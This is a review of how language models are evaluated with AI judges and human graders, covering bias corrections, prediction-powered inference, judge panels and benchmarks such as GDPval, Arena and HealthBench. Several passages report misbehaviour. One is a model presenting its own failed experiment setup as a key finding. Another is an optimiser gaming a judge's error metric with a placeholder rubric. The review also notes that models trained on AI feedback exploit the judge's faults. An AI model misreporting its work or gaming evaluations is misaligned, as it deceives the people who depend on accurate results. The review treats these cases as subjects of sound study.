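Length bias is harder to correct because people sometimes prefer longer answers for good reason. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports a correlation of 0.79 between length and human quality scores on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries. Removing the effect of length there made it harder to pick out the best summaries, but the same correction helped on LLMBar, a test in which length is unrelated to quality.

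A developer should therefore correct only the part of a judge's preference that people don't share, as Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. They model the judge's score as

judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the response,

where the features might be length, tone or formatting. A γ of zero for length means that the judge values length just as people do, and a positive γ means that it overvalues length. A small set of human labels is enough to estimate β and γ and then adjust the judge. In tests with six judges on two benchmarks, the adjusted verdicts matched human ratings better than the raw ones.

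Self-preference is difficult to measure because a judge that prefers its own answer may have written the better one. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every judge it tested, all of which handle images as well as text. Self-preference was fairly strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o, and the Qwen models also tended to favour one another's answers.

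*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that much of the reported bias comes from uncertainty about which answer is right, rather than from self-preference. A judge may pick its own wrong answer over another model's right one for either reason. To separate the two, the study replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose it. In reproductions of four well-known experiments, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the reported effects lost statistical significance. Some self-preference remained. A judge that fails to detect its own mistakes still inflates its own model's results, so the cause matters little to a developer who only wants an accurate score.

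### Prediction-powered inference

A developer doesn't need to know why a judge is wrong to correct its average. Suppose that people label n randomly chosen items that the judge has also labelled, and that the judge alone labels N others. The n items are the calibration set. A method that Angelopoulos and colleagues named prediction-powered inference in 2023 then estimates a model's win rate as

corrected rate = judge's rate on the N items − mean(judge label − human label) on the n items,

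where a label is 1 if the model wins and 0 if it loses. Survey statisticians have used an equivalent formula since the 1970s, as van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) point out in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the calibration items are a random sample. "Right" here means the rate that the same kind of annotators would have produced if they had labelled everything. The judge's quality affects only the variance:

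variance = Var(judge label) / N + Var(judge label − human label) / n.

Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new one 58% of the time. People label 200 more prompts, and the judge agrees with them on 150. Of the 50 disagreements, 33 are false wins for the new model and 17 are false losses. The judge therefore overstates the new model's win rate by (33 − 17)/200, or 8 points, and the corrected win rate is 50%.

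The differences between judge and human labels are 1, 0 or −1, so their average square is the share of disagreements, 0.25. Subtracting the squared bias, 0.08², leaves a variance of 0.2436, and dividing by 200 gives 0.00122. The judge's own term, 0.58 × 0.42 / 10,000, adds only 0.00002. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 0.035. The 200 human labels alone would also give about 0.035, or √(0.25/200), so the judge's 10,000 verdicts added almost no precision. The uncorrected estimate of 58% would have had a standard error of only 0.005 despite being wrong by 8 points.

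If a better judge agrees with people on 180 of the 200 prompts and overstates wins by 4 points, the variance of the differences falls to 0.0984 (0.10 − 0.04²) and the standard error to about 0.023. A developer would need roughly 480 human labels to do as well without the judge. Judging more prompts would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining variance comes from the calibration set. Even a million judged prompts would only reduce the standard error to 0.022.

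A tuned version of the method, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

corrected rate = human rate on the n items + λ × (judge's rate on the N items − judge's rate on the n items).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best λ is about 0.5 for the weaker judge and 0.8 for the better one. The table gives the standard error for each method and, in brackets, the number of human labels that would achieve the same error without a judge.

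| Method | 75% agreement, 8 points of bias | 90% agreement, 4 points of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.035 (200) | 0.035 (200) |
| Original correction | 0.035 (about 200) | 0.023 (about 480) |
| Tuned correction | 0.031 (about 270) | 0.021 (about 540) |

With the weaker judge, tuning adds the equivalent of about 70 human labels. Those labels would cost $70 to $700 or more at Lambert's prices, while the 10,000 AI verdicts would cost less than $100, so the judge may be worth using but doesn't change the size of the budget.

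### Tests on real preferences

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these corrections on human votes from the Arena website in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, using between 414 and 494 votes for each comparison. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same responses. The researchers used a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set and treated the win rate across all the votes as the true win rate.

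The researchers repeated the random split 1,000 times and calculated 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in about 900 of the splits. For the Qwen3 contest, intervals based on either judge's raw verdicts never contained it. With the tuned correction, the intervals contained it close to 90% of the time for every judge and contest, and they were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for the original correction.

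An older correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests, gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which are almost useless for a number between 0 and 1. The correction divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where sensitivity is the share of true wins that the judge recognises and specificity is the share of true losses that it recognises. For GPT-5.2 on the Qwen3 contest, these were 0.64 and 0.50, so the correction divides by 0.14, which magnifies any error about seven times.

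Chen and colleagues don't compare these results with those from the human votes alone. For 41 to 49 votes, the standard formula gives intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the tuned ones. The correction made the judges' verdicts safe to use, but the verdicts seem to have added no precision. The measured error rates also suggest a limited gain, since even with ideal tuning the verdicts would make each human label worth about 28% more in the best case and 2% more in the worst.

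Reward models bring a further difficulty because their scores have no natural scale. Van der Laan and van der Laan tested several public reward models as judges of human preferences, using 100 human labels. When they applied the original correction to the raw scores, the mean squared error was 0.495, compared with 0.0014 for the labels alone. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.70 and 0.04 in a win rate. The corrected estimate is still right on average, but the scores vary so much that 100 labels are too few to estimate their mean error precisely. For example, scores with a standard deviation of 7 would produce a mean squared error of about 7²/100, or 0.49.

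The remedy is to fit a straight line from scores to human labels on the calibration set, then average the fitted values over all the items. This removed the damage, but the estimate beat the labels alone by only 2.4% in mean squared error, equivalent to having about 102 labels instead of 100. On questions with a correct answer, the gain was 9.8%. With 400 labels, the method identified the best model in 64.6% of trials. These judges were public reward models, and a stronger judge might save more labels. A developer should still compare any corrected estimate with the plain average of the human labels.

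A developer can also limit estimates of the judge's error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this while estimating the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. If people find 10 failures in the calibration set and the judge catches 8, the method requires the judge's true detection rate to lie between about 0.60 and 0.88. The range narrows as labels accumulate. The limits can slightly bias the estimate when the true rate falls outside them, but they stop a few unrepresentative labels from producing absurd estimates. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%. When it also split the items by the judge's confidence, the reduction was up to about 30% against the strongest alternative. The largest gains came with very few labels.

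### Panels of judges

Polling more judges helps little when they share the same biases, and the correlation between their errors shows how little. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.39 no panel, however large, is worth more than about 2.6 judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly AI judges' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' majority vote was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge, whereas it would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining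 the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Many of the items were chosen because people disagree on them, which may make the judges look worse, but Kohli found a similar loss of independence on RewardBench, a test with clearer answers.

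Even the strongest models from different companies still share many errors when used as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, did find a benefit from mixing model families, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

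| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading and 5 open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

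The last column measures independent information, not accuracy. On RewardBench, the three leading models together were right 93.3% of the time, and the mixed panel of eleven 91.5%. On a set of safety comparisons where the leading models were individually much weaker, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. So weak judges are more useful when the strong ones make many errors.

Shared errors also distort claims about which model is better. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, and a careless analyst may treat these as 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one part of RewardBench. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

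Weak AI judges can be worth keeping when human labels are available to calibrate them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared the five most accurate judges with the full panel, using human or reference labels to learn how much to trust each judge. On RewardBench 2, the full panel of 174 reward models gave the correct response a typical probability of 99.4%, compared with 98.7% for the top five. Once labels show that a judge is right only 30% of the time, its votes can be reversed, making it as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. Without this calibration, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy, so the full panel's advantage depends on the calibration set, which held half of each benchmark (about 175 to nearly 1,500 pairs).

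With fewer labels, votes have to be combined in a simple way. If seven judges each choose A or B, there are 128 possible patterns of votes, so 200 labels provide an average of fewer than two examples per pattern. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) found in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* that simple weights had lower error than a full table of patterns in 16 of 20 tests on real data. The table did better on artificial data where the meaning of one judge's vote depended on the others', but only once the labels covered all the patterns. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use human scores to predict which judges will be reliable on each item. Their results were best with about five to eight of the ten available judges.

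### A limit on label savings

The newest models are the hardest to evaluate this way, because they may be better than any available judge. Suppose that several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right and some more. On each extra question, the model's correct answer differs from the judge's, so the judge marks it wrong. The judge then ranks the models in exactly the reverse of the correct order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They also found a milder version in practice. Replacing the official answers to the MMLU knowledge test with those of Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on it, put the test's ten best models badly out of order.

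A calibration set removes the bias, but their main theorem limits how many labels the judge can save. The largest possible gain from any number of AI verdicts is

gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. A gain of 2 means that 100 human labels do the work of 200. Let b be the evaluated model's true score and a the share of items on which the judge agrees with the human labels. If

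0.5 ≤ a ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most 2. In other words, a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half the labels.

Suppose a new model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge is right about 900 of the answers. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, twice as many as the model. At best, it catches all 50 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 100 good ones, so two thirds of its rejections are false alarms. In that case, combining its verdicts with 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 285 human labels would give alone, a gain of about 1.4.

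The theorem assumes that the developer picks the calibration items at random, labels are pass or fail, and the estimate is unbiased. It also treats the judge as a black box and doesn't use the content of the prompts. A related result covers judges that report probabilities. Shen and colleagues' method falls outside the theorem because it accepts some bias. Sampling more heavily from difficult items might also do somewhat better. The most important exception is a task that is much easier to check than to do. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

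In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, pass-or-fail judges exceeded a gain of 2 only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the gain depends on the gap between the judge and the evaluated model, and a new model at the top of the rankings has no much stronger model to judge it.

In comparisons between two leading chat models, b is a win rate near 50%. Any judge that agrees with people more than half the time then violates the condition a ≤ b, so the theorem doesn't apply. The judge with 90% agreement in the earlier example did exceed a gain of 2. But an unbiased judge has to agree with people on more than 85% of pairs to do this, which is often impossible because people disagree with each other. If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, roughly the rate in the summary data that Lee and colleagues used, even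 a judge that always predicted the majority view would match a single annotator at most about 85% of the time. A developer can then again expect to save about half the labels at best. Combining several annotators' votes into each label would raise the limit on agreement, but each label would cost several times as much.

### When to renew the calibration set

A correction measured on one model may be wrong for another, because the judge's bias depends on what it is judging. In Chen and colleagues' Arena data, GPT-5.2's raw verdicts gave almost exactly the right win rate for Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a wrong one in every split for Claude Opus 4 against Qwen3, even though only the opponent and the mix of prompts had changed. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, a developer has to estimate the bias again for every model.

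Suppose a judge overstated the old model's win rate by 8 points and overstates the new one's by 12, perhaps because the new model writes longer answers. Subtracting the old 8 points leaves an error of 4 points that the confidence interval doesn't reflect. A developer could check whether the old correction still holds, but a reliable check would take enough labels to build a new calibration set. With 200 labels per model and 75% agreement, each bias estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the difference between them has a standard error of about 5, so a 4-point change would usually go unnoticed.

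Changing the judge also requires new labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparison results when the judge model changes. Judges trained on human data raise a similar concern, and *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such judges remain useful as newer models appear.

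The right time to renew a calibration set therefore depends more on changes to the model, the judge or the mix of prompts than on how much time has passed. The model changes at every step of a training run, and people can't label responses from every version. A developer can use the judge to track progress and collect new human labels for the few versions that matter to a decision, such as whether to release the model. The prompts and instructions can stay the same, but people have to label the new model's own responses. In a method like Shen and colleagues', the developer can still use old labels to set a range for the judge's error rates, if the range is wide enough to allow for change.

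## Evaluations that people still grade

A model trained on AI feedback needs a separate test, because an AI judge with the same faults as the one used in training will reward answers that exploit those faults. Suppose training raises a model's score by 10 points, but 6 of those points come from longer answers that people find no better. The judge will count all 10 points as improvement, however many answers it grades.

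*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI judge that stopped working while its measured error improved. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser repeatedly rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 each time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser kept the placeholder.

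Developers can use human labels to correct an AI judge's average error statistically, but for important decisions they often have people grade the model's work directly. These human evaluations stay independent only if nobody trains on the results or uses them to choose which version to release.

### Blind comparison by professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience and based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. On a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same field ranked the human and AI versions without being told which was which. The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported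 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. They most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert, unlike the original grader, preferred the model's work.

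Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts on 66%. This five-point gap may understate how much the grader could improve, because a grader that always predicted the majority view could match individual experts up to about 82% of the time, leaving ties aside. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human grading and don't consider the automatic grader a full substitute. The human grading was not perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

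The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of graders. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether AI work on freelance projects, including architecture, animation and 3D design, is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in late 2025, around the time of the 47.6% result on GDPval. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because they think the best models will matter most in a few specialised ones.

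### Executive decisions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 business problems that 47 experts wrote from their own cases. A problem might depend on a detail such as the role of the works council in a German personnel decision. Two experts gave each anonymous response five general scores from 1 to 5, graded it against a checklist written for that problem, and ranked it against the other responses. A response counted as solving the problem if its average score was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist.

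For 33 of the problems, the experts who wrote the questions also wrote ideal answers, which others graded blind. DeepSeek-V4 separately judged the models' responses.

| Source of the response | Problems solved | Experts' average score | AI judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert (33 problems) | 92.4% | 4.33 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 |
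| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 2.72 |

The test's design partly explains the human lead. The people who wrote the ideal answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had rewritten their questions, about 30 times on average, until a small Claude model failed at least 40% of the checklist. In the rankings, graders placed the human answer first 74% of the time. The rankings are better evidence that the models fell short because they depend less on the checklists, but 33 problems is a small sample.

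The AI judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts did, but it scored the best and worst models 1.82 points apart, compared with the experts' 1.10. It could therefore replace people for ranking these models, but not for deciding whether one meets a fixed standard.

The judge's rankings also correlated better with an individual expert's than two experts' rankings did with each other. Arnal and colleagues call this an artefact of the exaggerated scores. That is doubtful, because the correlation they used depends only on the order of the responses. A simpler explanation is that the judge is more consistent than any single person, which would raise the correlation whether or not it understands the problems as well as the experts do.

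### Grading against an employer's standard

Ranking two pieces of work shows which is better, but both may be unusable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) instead grades models by the standard that the research group Epoch AI applies to its own staff. A model's score is the share of rubric items that its work meets, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the first round, in October, gave six models 11 tasks.

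Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This might have scored well on a rubric that required only a clear, surprising finding, but a researcher who knew how such experiments fail could see that the setup was at fault.

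*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and again none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the important results. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

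The test measures whether work is acceptable to one employer, not to employers across the economy. Each of the 11 equally weighted tasks can move the average by up to nine points, so a few tasks could account for much of a 17-point gap. The scores may also understate progress, because Epoch removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 learned to do it acceptably most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that work.

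### Votes from users

Arena gets its judgments from the people who wrote the prompts. A visitor types a request, receives responses from two hidden models and votes for one, and the site then reveals their names. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, as developers do when they train a reward model, except that each chat model gets one score for all its responses. On Arena's scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400)),

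so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. This can show what users like in requests that no benchmark designer would have thought of. It can't show that they were right to like it.

In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Arena's leaderboard for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The released version ranked about 30 places lower. Arena said Meta had not followed its policy as intended. Arena also changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, then reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the release. If 27 versions are equally good and luck moves each score by about 10 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 20 points better than it is.

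Arena replied that any developer can test models before release and that it lists scores only for models that are publicly available. Votes cast after a developer has chosen which model to release would remove the part of the lead that came from luck. They would not remove the advantage of having 27 chances to find out what voters like, which is real on Arena but may not carry over to other uses. The study also found that training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts graded by an AI judge, not the live vote. The objection is fair, but the result still shows how much a model can gain from training on prompts like those in a test.

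Another problem is that voters reward length and formatting. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Arena's researchers added differences in length, headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry model, so that these features no longer raised a chatbot's score. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The method can only correct for measured features, so correcting for flattery would require a way to measure it. It may also remove credit for length that users wanted.

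Votes on working software are harder to win with style alone, because voters can use the product. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 votes comparing pairs of websites that AI agents had built. They removed ties, near-identical pairs and sites that failed to build, and kept only votes from people who had spent one to ten minutes trying the sites. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the vote correctly 65.6% of the time from the code. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding a record of another model clicking through the site raised it to 69.1%. The same evidence did not significantly improve GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions.

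A 9-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 20,160 earlier votes, scored highest, at 70.2%. Each pair has only one vote, so the highest achievable score is unknown. If users agree with one another about as often as GDPval's experts do, a model could still score higher.

Chi and colleagues also trained a website-building model with a reward model based only on recordings of use. Compared with a reward based on code alone, this cut the length of the generated code by 35.7% and build failures by 7.2 percentage points. But when developers train a reward model on Arena votes, as they also did for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, later Arena rankings are no longer fully independent of the training signal.

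### Physicians write the criteria and a model applies them

For HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading responses to 5,000 medical conversations, and assigned each criterion between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a response meets, so the same criteria can be used to grade new models without further work from physicians.

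OpenAI checked the grader on 34 criteria that apply to many of the conversations and that several physicians had agreed were relevant. It measured agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on met and unmet criteria so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. Physicians agreed with one another only 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the criterion.

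This supports using GPT-4.1 in place of one physician for those criteria. It is weaker support for the thousands of criteria that a physician wrote for a single conversation, and it doesn't cover harms that no criterion mentions. A model trained against a similar judge could also learn to exploit errors that the judge shares with GPT-4.1. Physicians would catch some of these errors if they regraded a sample of the trained model's responses.

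### Cost, repeatability and graders who cannot tell

For GDPval's main results, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model. An expert's first assessment of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 at typical wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. Repeat assessments are probably quicker, but the experts are likely to earn more than typical wages. EuroExec took more than 4,000 hours for six models.

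Disagreement between graders matters less for an average than for a single verdict. Two EuroExec experts rank a pair of responses the same way only about two thirds of the time, yet 150 problems would have been enough to rank the six models reliably. But those rankings are reliable only for that group of experts. Arnal and colleagues expect another group to produce different numbers, and say adding newer models will become harder as they lose access to the original graders. If a new model scores five points higher with new graders, part of the difference may come from the graders. Having the new graders regrade some old responses would help show how much, at extra cost.

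More money doesn't help if the graders cannot tell which answer is right. Suppose a new model gives the better answer in a share w of comparisons, and graders recognise the better answer with probability q. They will then prefer the new model in

observed win rate = wq + (1 − w)(1 − q)

of the comparisons. If w is 0.8 and q is 0.9, the observed rate is 74%, and about 17 comparisons are enough to distinguish it from a tie. If q falls to 0.6, the rate is 56%, and the developer needs about 270. At GDPval's $86 each, the cost rises from about $1,500 to $23,000. At a q of 0.5 no number of comparisons will reveal the improvement, and if a wrong answer looks more convincing than the right one, q is below 0.5 and the better model loses.

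HealthBench gave an early sign of this limit. Physicians shown answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models wrote better ones, but physicians shown answers from the April 2025 models did not. GPT-4.1 graded these answers too, so its bias toward thorough responses may explain part of the result. Even so, people who can't improve an answer may also struggle to find its faults. For such work, developers need ways to supervise a model other than asking a person which answer is better.

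## Judging style, creativity and personality

Readers often agree that one story is better than another without being able to say why. Rubrics and constitutions rely on reasons people can put into words, so a pipeline built on them may miss part of what people like. The articulability gap is the part of shared human preference that a model can learn from examples but written criteria miss. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this gap in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

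Researchers gathered 317 million existing human judgments on 2.8 million texts, including votes, acceptances and prizes, such as upvotes on a Reddit story or a conference's decision to accept a paper. They turned these judgments into 42 tasks, each requiring a model to predict which texts people favoured.

### Programs, rubrics and a model that reads the text

For each task, Spangher and colleagues compared three kinds of model:

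- The program model uses only checks that a computer can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass or how a story is divided into paragraphs.
- The rubric model adds criteria in words, which an AI judge scores. One criterion for stories is whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages.
- The full model also reads the text itself and learns directly from people's choices.

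All of them learn from those choices, but the program and rubric models learn only how much weight to give each check or criterion.

A model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5, so only the part above 0.5 counts as a successful prediction. The share of this predictable preference that written criteria capture is

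articulable share = (rubric model's score − 0.5) / (full model's score − 0.5),

and the articulability gap is the rest. On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt, the program model scores 0.609 at predicting upvotes, the rubric model 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulable share is therefore 0.165/0.292, or 57%, which leaves a gap of 43%. Programs alone capture 0.109/0.292, or 37%.

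### Missed criteria and misleading cues

The gap would look too large if the search for criteria had missed useful ones. Spangher and colleagues estimated the loss with capture-recapture, a method for working out how many species a survey has not yet seen. If nearly every criterion in the latest round of proposals is already known, few probably remain. The estimate is

value of missing criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ),

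where G is the improvement from the search so far and μ is the share of the latest proposals that are new. For story upvotes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.37, so further searching should have added at most about 0.009.

Adding criteria from three other published search methods raised the rubric model's score from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the estimated gain. The estimate was too low on ten of the thirteen tasks where the researchers could check it, so they also calculated a stricter ceiling that includes both the extra criteria and the estimate. For story upvotes, this ceiling is 0.712, which raises the articulable share to 73%. Across the thirteen tasks, the average gap falls from 38% to 21%.

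Better instructions for the AI judge would have added at most 0.05 to the rubric model's score, and a better judge at most 0.031. But the study had no rubric written by an expert in the field, who might have named something that the automatic search could not.

The full model could also score too high by learning cues that have nothing to do with quality, such as the hour at which somebody posted a joke. To detect this, the researchers scrambled the words of each text. If a criterion supposedly about pacing still separates popular texts from unpopular ones after scrambling, it must be measuring vocabulary or length. They also compared texts within groups of similar length, date or topic, and had a language model judge whether each remaining feature was part of the work's quality. To test this audit, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of the others. The audit caught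 the mark even when it was flatteringly described as "typographic closure after the punchline".

Their harshest correction strips the full model's predictions of everything that varies with a suspicious feature. For story upvotes, which had 70 such features, the score fell from 0.792 to 0.737. This is still above the ceiling of 0.712 and leaves a gap of about 11%. But on ten of thirteen tasks, the full model fell to or below the level of the rubric model. Spangher and colleagues regard those ten results as uninformative because the correction also removes real quality (a longer story may be better partly because it is longer). That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a gap is solid for story upvotes and academic citations and much weaker for most other tasks.

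### Differences between fields and judges

By the main measure, written criteria capture at least 85% of predictable preference in a typical coding, mathematics, law or journalism task, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The table gives results for some individual tasks, and its last column uses the stricter ceiling.

| What the model predicts | Programs | With rubrics | Full model | Articulable share | Stricter share |
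|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for Reddit stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% | 73% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% | 69% |
| Papers chosen as conference highlights | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% | 78% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% | 86% |
| Upvotes for Reddit jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% | 95% |
| Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% | 100% |
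| Wigleaf's list of the best very short stories | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 100% | – |

Written criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal predict votes on jokes well, which surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. A program usually can't check these criteria, however. Program checks also miss some of what people prefer in mathematics, because people vote for answers that are clear and elegant as well as correct.

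Expert selections were the easiest judgments to describe, and crowd votes were the hardest. The contrast is sharpest in fiction, where the Wigleaf list shows no gap and Reddit votes show one of the largest. But no model predicts the Wigleaf list well, with a score of about 0.6. This may mean that the editors' taste is simple to state, or that all the models missed most of it. The Wigleaf and Reddit stories are also different. Academic papers make a fairer comparison because experts and crowds judge the same kind of text. For papers, the articulable share is 64% for conference highlights, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The order is the same as in fiction, but the differences are small.

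Gaps also tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares but changes too often to write down. Two annotators who looked for what texts in the gap had in common mentioned clear writing, a twist or a wider point at the end, and novelty. These qualities are easy to list in a rubric, but an AI judge still has to recognise a good twist, and novelty depends on what the other writers in the group have already done.

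### What human choices add to written criteria

Once the full model has learned from people's choices, it can score new stories without their help. The gap therefore reflects the limits of written instructions more than the limits of what AI can learn to judge. People still have to supply the choices, even if a model then applies what it learned millions of times. Each doubling of the training data raised the full model's score by roughly 0.03, and for story upvotes the improvement had not levelled off at nearly 77,000 stories.

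The choices in the study were by-products of people reading, voting and editing, so none of this shows that developers need to pay annotators for comparisons. Spangher and colleagues prefer such data partly because people who know they are being watched tend to choose for reasons they can state. If that is right, paid comparisons would miss some of the same preferences that rubrics miss, but the study doesn't test this.

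The gap affects which text a pipeline selects. When the rubric model and the full model chose different stories as the best for a prompt, readers had favoured the full model's choice 1.5 times as often as the rubric model's. When they differed on which paper would be most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often.

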